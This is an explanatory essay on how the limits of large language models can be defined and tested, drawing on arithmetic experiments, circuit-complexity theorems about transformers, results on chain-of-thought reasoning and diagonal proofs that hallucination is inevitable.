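# Can the limits of large language models be mapped, and what would that contribute to ethics and policy?

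## What it means to say that a language model cannot do something

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained to predict text and then, in most cases, trained further to follow instructions and solve problems. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on LLMs. Their abilities are uneven. By 2026 LLMs had produced a proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow, while small LLMs still got three-digit multiplications wrong (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, *Close enough?*, 2026). To find the limits of these abilities, researchers prove theorems, run tests, make forecasts and examine the computations inside the networks. A usable claim about a limit specifies the system, the task, the level of reliability and the test conditions. Many claims leave one of these out, which is one reason careful papers can seem to disagree even about whether LLMs can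 add.

On 14 October 2020, researchers from OpenAI, Stanford and other universities met to discuss GPT-3, then the largest publicly disclosed model of its kind. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (Tamkin, Brundage and colleagues, 2021) summarises the meeting, which addressed two broad questions: what such models can and cannot do, and how their widespread use would affect society. The second question depends on the first. Participants disagreed, for instance, about whether machine-written disinformation would be cheaper than disinformation written by people, which depends partly on how well the model writes. One participant thought GPT-3 could do so many things that nobody could list all its uses in advance, let alone make sure they were safe. The research questions that emerged included how to understand the limits of LLMs and what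 tests could show that a model is safe or unsafe for a particular use.

### How a language model works

An LLM operates on tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Numbers are split up too. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, receives a long number in groups of three digits from the left, with any one or two remaining digits as a last group (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026, *AI-rithmetic*). The number 12345678 thus reaches the network as 123, 456 and 78, which makes it awkward to line up digits in columns.

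The network turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Almost all current LLMs use a design called the transformer. In each transformer layer, a mechanism called attention updates each token's list with a weighted mix of information from other tokens. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) gives the example "The student chose the class because it was easy", where attention lets the network connect "it" with "class". The parameters are the adjustable numbers that determine all these weightings; GPT-3 had 175 billion. One run from input to output, called a forward pass, produces a score for every token in the vocabulary. Software converts the scores into probabilities, selects a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

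In pretraining, an algorithm goes through an enormous collection of text and code and adjusts the network's parameters so that it gives a higher probability to the token that came next. The resulting base model continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers then train it on sample requests with good responses, and after that usually apply reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and further adjustments make high-scoring answers more likely. The scores can reflect people's preferences or, in mathematics and programming, a check of whether the answer is right.

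The network has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited number of sequential steps of computation before it must output a token. A chain of thought loosens this limit because the model writes intermediate text before its answer and can use the result of one step as input to the next. Developers train recent models specifically to do this. The model also runs inside a scaffold, the software that supplies prompts, tools, memory and repeated attempts. When a chatbot uses a small program to do a sum, the scaffold runs the program and returns the result.

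### When a model counts as able

A model that gets a sum wrong may be unable to add, or the question may have been badly put. Telling these apart requires an account of what "can" means. Harding and Sharadin's *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* adapts one from a century of philosophical argument about human abilities. On the traditional "conditional analysis", a person can swim if she would swim were she to try. In Harding and Sharadin's version, a model can do a task if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds across many instances of the task when it "tries".

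The quotation marks are theirs, and the term does not imply that a model has a will. In their sense, a model tries to do a task when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at that task. Their behavioural test is that the output should change when someone alters the input in a way that matters to the task, and stay the same when the alteration does not matter. For example, suppose a model answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?". If it is trying to add, its answer should change when 23 is replaced with 24, but not when "What is" is replaced with "What is the sum of". If the prompt had begun with an instruction to output 57 whatever the question, the answer would still be correct, but it would not change when 23 was replaced with 24, so the model would not have been trying to add.

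This condition rules out flukes. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program that ignores its input and picks every token at random. The program has some chance of producing any correct answer an LLM has ever given, but nobody would credit it with the LLM's abilities. The trying condition also gives evaluators a way to test for a capability. An evaluator defines success, generates many instances of the task, runs them under several sets of conditions and discards the outputs that were not attempts. If the model reliably succeeds on the remaining instances under at least one set of conditions, it has the capability. If the evaluator had to discard nearly all the outputs, the test is only weak evidence for or against the capability.

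One also has to decide which parts of a system count as the model. Harding and Sharadin count only the core function that turns a list of tokens into scores, as fixed by its design and parameters. They treat the prompt, the rule for selecting tokens, the content filters and even the tokeniser (the program that cuts up the text) as background conditions. They admit that this choice is largely a convention. Their rule of thumb is that whatever stays fixed in every evaluation belongs to the model, and that a sufficiently elaborate scaffold makes a new model. The convention can give odd results. Bie and colleagues found that GPT-5 was more accurate on long additions when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three, the size of its digit groups. Harding and Sharadin's convention attributes that weakness to background conditions rather than to GPT-5, although the network was trained with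 its tokeniser. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge this oddity, but reply that a non-standard way of cutting up the text sometimes improves a model's results.

The conditional analysis is useful for understanding refusals. Developers use reinforcement learning to make models decline harmful requests, and clever prompts can often undo the effect. On this analysis, the training changed how often the model tries but had little effect on what happens when it does, so a refusal is not evidence of a limit. The analysis has more difficulty with a model trained so well that no prompt could ever bring out an attempt. Most people would say that the model had lost the ability, yet "if it tried, it would succeed" may still be true of it. Harding and Sharadin concede the problem and suggest a repair, borrowed from the literature on human ability, that requires some action leading to success to be practically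 available to the model. They measure availability for an LLM by the probability of the outputs that would count as that action, so in this case "cannot" differs only in degree from "almost never will".

They also acknowledge that their test measures only behaviour, so it cannot distinguish between two capabilities that would always produce the same outputs, such as understanding a text and being very sensitive to which words occur together. This limitation matters a great deal for claims about understanding, though not for many practical purposes.

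### Five things a limit can belong to

Even with "can" defined, a sentence of the form "LLMs cannot do X" may be about any of five things.

| The limit belongs to | Example | What could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Any computer | No program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will ever stop running | Nothing |
| An architecture | Some inherently step-by-step problems are beyond a transformer in a single forward pass, as Millière and Buckner note | Another design, or a chain of thought |
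| A training method | Pretraining alone does not produce a model that reliably follows instructions | Training of another kind |
| One trained model | BERT, an early language model from Google, judged whether one sentence follows from another largely by crude cues such as shared words, and did badly where the cues misled | Further training, or a successor |
| A model with its scaffold | A chatbot behind a perfect content filter cannot show its users a forbidden text, even if the model inside can write it | A change to the software |

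The claim "LLMs cannot multiply large numbers" would be false if it were about computers in general. Any computer can follow the long multiplication method taught in school. Multiplying two *n*-digit numbers this way takes about *n*² single-digit multiplications, and only memory and time limit the size of the numbers.

Whether a transformer can multiply long numbers without writing out intermediate steps depends on how precisely it stores its internal values. *How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) proves that if the number of layers and the number of bits per value are fixed, the width the network needs grows faster than any polynomial in the lengths of the numbers and the required answer. The proof uses circuit complexity, the mathematics of what networks of simple logical operations can compute. If the number of bits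 can instead grow with the logarithm of the input length, a fixed number of layers and a width of order *n*² are enough for numbers of length *n*. Feng and colleagues liken the first case to the 4-bit and 8-bit formats that save money in deployment, and the second to ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. The theorem describes how the requirements grow, but doesn't give the number of digits at which a particular model will start to fail.

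Training may fail to find the right parameters for a task even when they exist. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny two-layer transformer to multiply pairs of four-digit numbers. With standard training, on questions and answers only, it got under 1% right, and so did a twelve-layer version. The two-layer network scored 100% when they trained it by a method called implicit chain of thought. The training examples at first spelled out the intermediate calculations, and the researchers removed more of them at each stage until only the question and the answer were left.

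The reason for the failure lies in the structure of the task. Number the digits from the right, starting at zero, and write *a*ᵢ and *b*ⱼ for the digits of the two factors. Digit *k* of the product is

*c*ₖ = (*s*ₖ + *r*ₖ₋₁) mod 10, where *s*ₖ is the sum of all products *a*ᵢ*b*ⱼ with *i* + *j* = *k*,

and *r*ₖ₋₁ is the carry from the column before. The digits in the middle draw on the most products and on a carry that depends on all the earlier ones. Standard training quickly found the digits at both ends and then got stuck, with four middle digits that it never learned. So "transformers cannot learn to multiply four-digit numbers" was true of one way of training this network and false of another. Nor is the failure absolute even for the standard way, since Bai and colleagues cite a model of two billion parameters that reached 95% after fine-tuning.

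Trained models differ widely in how well they multiply. In October 2026, Bolton and colleagues gave five small models 16,991 multiplications in the form "x × y =" and allowed at most ten tokens of output, which leaves no room for a chain of thought. On problems with two three-digit numbers, Google's Gemma-4-E2B got 2.6% right and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-2B got 26.5%. Larger models are tested on harder problems, and their results depend heavily on the test conditions. In *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025) tested eight leading models of 2025 on numbers with up to 15 significant digits and told them not to use calculators or code. With its reasoning set to the minimum, GPT-5 multiplied correctly 14.2% of the time and produced an average of 21 tokens per problem. With reasoning at the maximum, it was right 97.8% of the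 time and produced 8,749 tokens. DeepSeek v3.1 went from 20.2% to 63.6%. But a long chain of thought does not guarantee a correct answer, since Gemini 2.5 Flash generated more than 13,000 tokens per multiplication and got only 27.8% right.

Kreitner and colleagues could not rule out that companies' closed models used a hidden tool, so they treat those models' scores as upper bounds. Earlier models showed the same general pattern. In *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023), GPT-4's score on multi-digit multiplication rose from 4% to 77% when it wrote out its steps.

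<br>

When a model can use a tool to calculate, arithmetic is no longer the difficulty. The best evidence is a test by Bie and colleagues, who asked several leading models to add pairs of numbers of every length from 1 to 100 digits. All of them became much less accurate as the numbers got longer, except Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution, which usually wrote a short program. Its remaining errors came from not using the tool or from miscopying the tool's answer. Neither error is specific to addition, so we should expect both in multiplication too. They are real limits of the model and tool together, but they are limits in handing over the calculation and copying the result.

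"Large" has meant three digits, fifteen digits and a hundred digits, so people who disagree about whether LLMs can multiply large numbers could both be reporting these results correctly.

### What successes and failures can show

It is harder to show that a model cannot do something than to show that it can. A model can do a task if it reliably succeeds under even one set of conditions, so to establish that it cannot, one would have to show that it fails under all of them, and there are far too many prompts, settings and scaffolds to try. For example, the 500 multiplication problems given to GPT-5 at the minimal setting provided a decent estimate of its accuracy at that setting, but did not show that it would get almost everything right at another. Repeating a failed test reduces the statistical uncertainty about that test without showing how the model would perform under untried conditions.

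A single success refutes the claim that a model never does something, but not necessarily the claim that it cannot do it reliably, since even a program that answers at random sometimes succeeds. How much one success shows depends on the task. A valid proof of an open problem is nearly conclusive, because nobody finds one by chance and the model cannot have memorised a proof that did not exist. One correct answer to a yes-or-no question is almost no evidence, since a guess is often right. For dangerous capabilities, the threshold for saying that a model can do something may be lower because, as Harding and Sharadin point out, we may be concerned if it produces certain outputs even once.

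Failures are still evidence, and they are stronger evidence the harder the testers have worked at elicitation, that is, at bringing out the model's best performance. Bie and colleagues tried several other wordings and found none that did significantly better, which is some evidence that the wording did not cause the failures. But the prompt they report asked for only the answer. Kreitner and colleagues found that GPT-5 scored 98.4% on addition and subtraction with maximal reasoning. The two findings are compatible because Kreitner and colleagues used much shorter numbers, and together they give little support to any unqualified statement about whether LLMs can add. The theorem of Feng and colleagues covers every possible setting of the parameters at once, which no series of tests can do, but it applies only to networks that meet its assumptions.

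The asymmetry rests on a distinction that the linguist Noam Chomsky made famous in 1965, between competence, the underlying ability, and performance, what someone does on a given occasion. Harding and Sharadin illustrate it with a man called Kevin who can tell Ming vases from forgeries. In a badly lit room he makes mistakes, but he still has the ability. If he has seen all the vases before and remembers their labels, he will score perfectly even if he cannot detect forgeries. An LLM's score can likewise understate or overstate its ability. Chain-of-thought prompts and changes to the tokeniser have raised scores without any change to the model's parameters. Emre Kıcıman and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4 had largely memorised a standard collection of cause-and-effect questions, so a good score on it was little evidence of causal reasoning.

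Harding and Sharadin conclude that giving every model the same prompt is an unfair way to compare them. Conditions that suit one model may hamper another, so the comparison should use the best conditions for each. This standard could be abused, because the "best" prompt might contain the answer. Their trying condition rules out such prompts, but it makes more work for the evaluator.

A model can also be partly competent at a task, which an all-or-nothing score does not show. When Qwen3.5-2B got a product wrong in the tests by Bolton and colleagues, it was off by only 1.1% on average. When its tens digit was wrong, the digit still had the correct parity (odd or even) 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% expected by chance. The network evidently registers the size of the answer and something about its parity, but does not get the exact digits right. The other small models showed the parity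 effect weakly or not at all, so that finding applies only to this model and perhaps its relatives.

### "It only predicts the next word"

Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for a popular argument that concludes, without testing, that LLMs cannot reason, plan or calculate because they are trained to predict the next token and therefore do nothing else. They find two mistakes in it. The argument ignores the later stages of training, which optimise the model for things other than prediction, and it confuses the objective that shaped a system with a complete description of what the system does. They refer to a parallel with natural selection, which Alex Grzankowski and colleagues have drawn. Selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, but a complete description of what an eye does would have to include seeing.

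The small network studied by Bai and colleagues illustrates the second mistake. It was trained only to predict the next token, and the successful version did so by multiplying. Bai and colleagues found that parts of its first layer attended to one digit from each factor and stored information about the product of the two digits, while parts of its second layer gathered the stored products needed for the next digit of the answer.

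Exposing the fallacy does not show that any particular LLM reasons. Millière and Buckner take seriously the sceptical view that LLMs do well close to their training examples and badly far from them, and they note that trivial changes to a problem can still make performance collapse. They also accept that not every argument from how a model is built is a fallacy, since complexity theory can yield provable bounds on what a transformer can compute under given constraints, even before it is trained. Unlike the slogan about the next word, such a bound is derived from assumptions that one can check against the system in question.

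## Mathematical limits of the transformer architecture

Complexity theory studies which problems a given kind of machine can solve and how much time, memory or hardware it needs. Its theorems about transformers, such as Feng and colleagues' theorem on multiplication, hold regardless of what the network has learned, but small changes in their assumptions can greatly change the conclusions.

### Transformers as circuits

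Theorists usually treat a transformer as a recogniser of strings. The network takes a string of tokens and outputs yes or no, and its "language" is the set of strings for which it outputs yes. Many tasks can be put in this form. For example, "Where is the ball?" becomes "Is the ball under cup three?" The length of the string, *n*, may grow without limit, while the numbers of layers and attention heads stay fixed. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys what researchers have proved about such recognisers, mostly by comparing them with circuits.

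A circuit here is a diagram of logical gates with no loops. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate if at least one is, and a NOT gate reverses its single input. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. Depth measures computation time, because gates at the same level can work at once. Each circuit takes inputs of one length, so theorists work with families that contain one circuit for every length.

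The class TC⁰ consists of the problems that such a family can solve with these four kinds of gate when the number of gates grows no faster than some polynomial in *n* and the depth stays constant. Without majority gates, the same conditions define a smaller class, AC⁰. TC⁰ is large enough to include multiplication, division and sorting, as Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025) note in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*.

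A transformer resembles a circuit of this kind because each layer processes all positions of the input at the same time. At every position, attention takes a weighted average over the input, and the result goes through a calculation of fixed size. Only the averaging involves more numbers as *n* grows, and circuits with majority gates can do the necessary additions and divisions in a fixed number of steps. Each layer therefore corresponds to a fixed number of levels of gates. Since the number of layers is also fixed, a longer input makes the circuit wider but not deeper.

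What a transformer can compute also depends on the precision of its numbers. To give equal weight to *n* tokens, a network has to represent the fraction 1/*n*, which takes roughly log₂ *n* bits, or 20 for a million tokens. Theorists therefore often let the precision grow in proportion to log *n*. The main theorem is that, under this assumption, a transformer with a fixed number of layers and no chain of thought recognises only languages in TC⁰. Kolaitis and Sengupta state it for networks where every position can attend to every other. Today's LLMs attend only to earlier positions, which if anything makes them weaker when they answer without a chain of thought.

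If the number of bits is fixed, the upper bound on what the network can compute drops to AC⁰. Mathematicians proved in the 1980s that AC⁰ circuits cannot determine, for strings of every length, whether more than half the bits are 1. Feng and colleagues found a related contrast between fixed and logarithmic precision for multiplication. Neither upper bound could be much lower, because a transformer whose lists of numbers may grow polynomially with *n* can recognise everything in the corresponding class.

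### Five cups

Suppose that five cups stand in a row with a different object under each, and that someone swaps two cups at a time. The input is the list of swaps, and the question is which object ends up where. There are only 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 possible arrangements, so a simple machine with 120 internal states could follow any number of swaps by going through the list in order. In mathematical terms, each swap is a permutation of five objects, and the answer is the composition

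πₙ ∘ … ∘ π₂ ∘ π₁,

where π₁ is the first swap, π₂ the second, and ∘ means "after".

A transformer that answers in a single forward pass has a fixed number of layers, so it cannot apply an arbitrarily long list of swaps one by one. It could take a shortcut by combining neighbouring swaps into pairs, then the pairs into groups of four, and so on. A thousand swaps take ten rounds, and *n* swaps take about log₂ *n*. But the number of rounds still grows with the list, so a long enough list needs more rounds than the layers can carry out.

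A better shortcut would take the same number of rounds however long the sequence of swaps is. Such a shortcut exists for two cups, because the result depends only on whether the number of swaps is odd or even, and circuits with majority gates can count. A more elaborate form of counting works for three and four cups. It relies on a property of the permutations called solvability, which is absent with five cups.

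Barrington proved in the 1980s that composing permutations of five objects is as hard as any problem in NC¹, the class of problems that circuits can solve when each gate has at most two inputs and the depth grows like log *n*. If TC⁰ circuits could track five cups over lists of every length, they could solve everything in NC¹. Most theorists believe that these circuits cannot, a conjecture written as TC⁰ ≠ NC¹.

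*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) divides state tracking into four kinds, and tracking the cups belongs to the hardest. In a computer program, the four kinds, from easiest to hardest, are setting a variable once and never changing it, overwriting it with a new value, updating it from its own old value, and copying or swapping values between variables. If TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, no transformer with logarithmic precision can handle arbitrary swapping at every length, although an idealised transformer can handle the three easier kinds. This limit is specific to the architecture, since one version of Gated DeltaNet, which carries a stored state forward from token to token, can in principle track any system with finitely many states, including the cups.

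### What depends on unproved conjectures

Researchers have proved that these transformers stay within TC⁰, but proving that a particular problem lies outside TC⁰ is much harder. Kolaitis and Sengupta point out that nobody has even ruled out that TC⁰ contains every problem a computer can solve in polynomial time. If TC⁰ and NC¹ turned out to be equal, fixed-depth transformers could track five cups over sequences of any length without writing out intermediate steps, though they might need enormous width.

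The events of 2026 are a reason to put dates on such statements. In October, OpenAI's models proved that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false, as Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*. The hypothesis says, roughly, that certain logical puzzles take exponentially long to solve in the worst case, and theorists had used it to argue that many other problems are hard. Other conjectures were resolved as expected. In November, OpenAI and Anthropic produced proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P ≠ NP conjecture.

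Fortnow (2026) wrote in *Open No More* in early October that nothing OpenAI had just released brought the P versus NP question closer to an answer. Seven weeks later, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson felt that a proof of P ≠ NP was "not far" (Aaronson, *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, 2026).

TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ was still a conjecture in November 2026, and *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) describes it as a standard one. Lower bounds on circuit size are improving slowly. For circuits of unrestricted depth, *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors* (2026) proves that a certain problem on *N* bits needs on the order of *N*(log *N*)^η gates, for some constant η above zero, which is barely more than linear. Separating TC⁰ from NC¹ would require proving that some problem in NC¹ needs more than polynomially many gates,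 though only in circuits of fixed depth.

At least one strong limit on transformers needs no such conjecture. Lijie Chen, Binghui Peng and Hongxun Wu proved it for a task of repeated lookup, which Arunachalam, Dutt and colleagues (2026) describe in *Separating quantum circuits from classical LLMs*. The network starts with a number *i*, looks up entry *i* in one table, uses the result as the place to look in the next table, and so on. A transformer with *L* layers fails at a chain of *L* such steps whenever

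*H* × *d* × *p* ≤ *n*^(2^(−4*L*)),

where *H* is the number of attention heads per layer, *d* the length of the lists that each head handles and *p* the number of bits per value. The product on the left, called the width, measures how much information attention can carry to a position in one layer. So for any fixed number of layers, the width must grow as a power of the input length.

### What a chain of thought adds

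Writing down the arrangement after each swap removes the obstacle. If the cups start as ABCDE and the first move swaps positions 1 and 3, the model writes CBADE. If the next move swaps positions 3 and 5, it writes CBEDA. Each step needs only the latest arrangement and the next swap, so the work per step stays the same however long the list is. The model also runs a new forward pass for each token it writes, so the number of sequential steps now grows with the input.

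The number of tokens that the model may write determines how much it gains. Kolaitis and Sengupta collect the results for transformers with a fixed number of layers and logarithmic precision:

| Length of the chain for an input of length *n* | What the transformer can recognise |
|---|---|
| None, or proportional to log *n* | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to *n* | Every problem that a machine with finitely many states can solve, including the five cups, but nothing that takes more than quadratic time |
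| Polynomial in *n* | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |
| Unlimited | Whatever any computer can recognise |

The quadratic ceiling and the polynomial result apply to an idealised form of attention that averages over only the highest-scoring positions. The result in the last row also holds for softmax attention, which real models use.

A logarithmic chain adds little because, with a fixed vocabulary, the number of possible chains of log *n* tokens grows only polynomially with *n*. A wide circuit can check all of them at once and keep the one in which every token is what the transformer would have written. The number of possible chains of linear length grows exponentially, so this method no longer works.

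For the longer chains, the proofs show how a transformer can simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A Turing machine moves a reading head along a tape and rewrites one symbol at a time. The transformer cannot store the tape, but it can write down each move and each new symbol as a token. To determine what the machine would read next, it adds up all the moves so far to get the head's current position, finds the last time the head was there and retrieves the symbol written then. With an unlimited chain, the transformer has only the limits that all computers have, such as undecidability.

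This universality also depends on the details of the model. *Encoder–Decoder Transformers* (Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues, 2026) studies networks with the original two-part transformer design, a fixed number format and no information about the positions of tokens. These networks write tokens and read them back, yet they can recognise only properties that ignore the order of the input and count each token up to some maximum. They can check whether a string contains exactly five *a*'s, but not whether it contains more *a*'s than *b*'s. They could not solve the cups problem, because order matters there. If such a network's output never stops, it eventually repeats a sequence in which no token occurs twice.

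### How long the chain has to be

The table gives some minimum lengths for the chain. If TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, the chain for the five cups must grow faster than log *n*. A linear chain, with one token or group of tokens per swap, is long enough. It may not be the shortest possible, because a network wide enough to handle several swaps in one pass could write down the arrangement less often.

Two further bounds do not depend on unproven conjectures. A fixed-precision transformer that writes a logarithmic chain stays within AC⁰, and AC⁰ circuits cannot compute parity (whether the number of 1s in a string is odd), so it needs a longer chain even for that. A classical theorem also shows that some problems can be solved in cubic time but not in quadratic time. A linear chain is too short for those problems, at least in transformers that use the averaging form of attention.

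Kolaitis and Sengupta also cite work from 2025 by Alireza Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, who derived minimum chain lengths for a range of natural algorithmic problems. They studied transformers with hard attention, which selects only the positions with the highest scores. Actual LLMs use softmax attention, which tends to be more powerful, so these minimums may not hold for them. All these results describe how the chain must grow with the size of the problem, but we cannot use them to calculate how many tokens a particular model needs to follow a thousand swaps.

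### From theorems to real models

The theorems about growth imply very little about inputs of ordinary size. With the pairing shortcut for the cups, eighteen rounds are enough for 262,144 swaps, and a model with a context window of 256,000 tokens, Kolaitis and Sengupta's example, could not read many more. A transformer layer can in principle carry out one round by retrieving a partial result from a fixed distance back and combining it with the one it already has, and models with 28 or more layers are common. If such a model loses track of the cups over a list that fits in its window, the TC⁰ theorem does not explain the failure.

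The unconditional bound is even further from practice. Kurtulush (2026) calculated in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* that the bound would start to apply to the 28-layer Qwen-2.5-7B only when the number of tokens in the prompt had more than 10³⁴ digits. For the 64-layer Qwen-2.5-32B, the prompt would have to be longer still.

A better explanation for many failures is that training does not find parameters that would work. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) compared the predictions of seven theories, including AC⁰ and TC⁰, with the performance of small transformers and pretrained LLMs on a common set of tasks. No theory fitted all the results. Predictions that a task would be hard were right much more often than predictions that it would be easy. This makes sense, since an "easy" prediction often rests on a hand-constructed network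 that training may never find. For TC⁰, "easy" means only that the theory does not rule the task out.

Parity, for example, is in TC⁰, yet the transformers that Altabaa and colleagues trained on it could not fit even their training examples. Several other theories correctly predict that parity is hard, but they attribute this to limits on what transformers can express, whereas failure on the training examples points to a problem with optimisation. Theories that assume hard attention wrongly imply that transformers cannot determine which of two symbols is in the majority. Trained transformers learned to do this, even for longer strings than they had seen. Experiments by Bai and colleagues showed that training can fail on multiplication, another problem in TC⁰, as it did on parity.

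*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy* provides further evidence from a state-tracking benchmark. Transformers trained directly on its tasks failed on inputs longer than those in training, even when they only had to track variables that are set once, although parameters that would solve this task exist in theory. Models with recurrent components handled every task except arbitrary swapping on much longer inputs. They made only limited progress on swapping, although some such models can in principle do it perfectly.

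A chain of thought does not guarantee successful learning either. Huang and colleagues proved that standard training can teach a one-layer transformer to track permutations by writing out the intermediate states. On tasks that resemble turning a dial, the trained model could also solve much longer problems, but on permutations of five objects it could solve only problems longer by a constant factor, because some of its attention went to irrelevant parts of the text. They extended the range by training the model on its own chains of thought. At each stage, it trained on problems of one length and could then solve problems twice as long.

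Frontier models have trouble with long lists too. In the state-tracking benchmark, Gemini, Claude and GPT models did well when variables were set once or overwritten. On the harder kinds of problem, they got worse as the sequences grew, and their scores fell to nearly zero on the hardest. A small error rate at each step would be enough to produce such scores, so they do not show that the models hit the TC⁰ ceiling. A model that wrote out 10,000 steps, each with an independent 99.99% chance of being right, would get the whole list right only about 37% of the time.

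Tools change the problem again. According to *Learning to Read Events*, language models usually read a single event correctly but have difficulty combining many. The model can instead turn each event, such as "swap the second and fourth cups", into a line of input for a short program that keeps track of the arrangement. A theorem about a single forward pass does not limit this combined system, just as it did not limit the model that Bie and colleagues allowed to do addition by running code.

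### When writing out the steps helps

Even if the limits in the theorems do not apply at ordinary lengths, the theorems suggest that a chain of thought should help most with problems that require many successive steps. Kurtulush tested this on three fairly small open models, Qwen-2.5-7B, Qwen-2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each model answered questions from five standard benchmarks, once with its output tightly limited (usually to 32 tokens) and once with up to 2,048 tokens to write out its reasoning.

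On two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH, the chain of thought raised accuracy by 54 to 68 percentage points. On two sets of multiple-choice questions that mostly test knowledge, MMLU and ARC-Challenge, it changed accuracy by 0 to 5 points. Kurtulush had expected it to do harm there, but it did not. On writing short programs, scores rose by 23 points for the largest model and 9 for Llama, but fell by 29 for the smallest.

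Comparing problems within GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems, is more informative than comparing benchmarks. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen-2.5-32B by the number of calculation steps a problem requires.

| Steps required | Short answer only | With chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.2% | 97.9% |
| 2–3 | 53.8% | 94.8% |
| 4–6 | 18.0% | 91.5% |
| 7 or more (14 problems) | 7.1% | 92.9% |

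The gap stayed at 60 to 65 points when Kurtulush used a version of GSM8K with changed names and numbers, so memorised answers do not explain it.

The experiment supports the idea that these models can do only a few dependent steps without writing anything down, but it is weaker evidence for the complexity theory. Kurtulush assigns the mathematics benchmarks to a class of problems believed to be inherently sequential, but complexity classes describe how difficulty grows as inputs get longer without limit, and GSM8K problems need only about two to eight steps. The longer answers also gave the models more computation, and the design cannot separate the effect of that computation from the benefit of recording intermediate results. The models may also have seen some of the knowledge questions in training, which would leave little for a chain of thought to improve.

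### How the results looked in January 2025

In January 2025, Quanta Magazine's *Chatbot Software Begins to Face Fundamental Limitations* presented this research, alongside experiments in which GPT-4 failed at logic puzzles, as a sign of a "hard limit" to what LLMs can do. It described work by Peng and colleagues on combining facts, such as working out when Chopin's father was born from one statement naming the father and another giving his birth date. They first proved that a single-layer transformer cannot solve such tasks if it has too few parameters for the range of possible questions. They then extended the result to more layers by assuming a conjecture, and in December 2024 Peng and colleagues proved a version that does not require it. The article concluded that some such problems "will always be beyond the ability of transformer-based LLMs".

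That is a fair summary for a network of fixed size that has to answer at once. Peng was more precise, explaining that a larger model can solve harder problems, but if the problems grow as well, they become too hard again. The article's conclusion does not follow for a model that writes out its steps, because results on long chains were already available and the article discussed one of them. It dismissed chains of thought as a way to do "more sophisticated pattern matching", an interpretation that none of the theorems establishes. Haotian Ye, who had worked on the theory of chains of thought, warned in the article that training may not deliver the power a model has in theory, and that warning has held up well.

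The article also suggested that it might be time to consider alternatives to the transformer. Less than two years later, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic were proving theorems that complexity theorists had failed to prove for decades, including, by Aaronson's account, VP ≠ VNP. A long proof combines many smaller results, so a model with a general inability to combine results could not have produced one, but a model limited only in what it can do in one forward pass still could.

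## Impossibility proofs about hallucination and human-level learning

The theorems about fixed-depth transformers stop applying when the design changes or the model writes out its steps. Other proofs are meant to cover every design. Most concern hallucination, in which a model presents a false statement as fact. The "Ingenia theorem" is about whether a machine could learn human-like behaviour from data at all.

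### The diagonal argument

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, set up an artificial world in which every question has exactly one correct answer, and some computer program can work out all the answers. They call the function from questions to correct answers the ground truth. An LLM in this world learns from any number of questions paired with their correct answers. By their definition, it hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, its answer to at least one question differs from the ground truth.

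The proof adapts an argument that Georg Cantor used in the nineteenth century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. It uses a table with a row for each model, a column for each possible question, and the model's answer in each cell. One can then construct a ground truth that disagrees with model A on question 1, model B on question 2, model C on question 3, and so on down the diagonal.

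| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | **yes** | yes | no |
| Model B | no | **no** | no |
| Model C | no | yes | **yes** |
| Constructed truth | no | yes | no |

Each model in the table gets one of the three questions wrong. With a million rows, or infinitely many, every model would still get at least one question wrong. More training doesn't help, because Xu and colleagues give every model a separate row for each stage of its training, starting with the untrained network.

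The result becomes stronger if the correct answer to each question differs from the answers of all the models listed up to that point, which requires questions with more than two possible answers. Model A is then wrong about every question, model B is wrong about every question from question 2 onwards, and every model in the list is wrong about infinitely many questions.

The argument requires only a program that can fill in the table. It does not depend on any assumptions about transformers, training data or prompts, so it covers all current LLMs and any successor that runs on a computer. Xu and colleagues then extend it to every computable system. No program can list exactly those programs that always finish with an answer, so they drop the single list and apply the argument to one system at a time. The drawback is that the ground truth may now be different for each system.

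The proof does not give an error rate for the questions people ask. Its ground truth is a function constructed only to contradict the models, and does not describe anything in the world. By the same reasoning, a pocket calculator hallucinates, because some computable function gives 5 for 2 + 2 and otherwise agrees with the calculator. Even infinitely many errors can be harmless if they occur only on questions nobody would ask, such as those longer than a billion characters.

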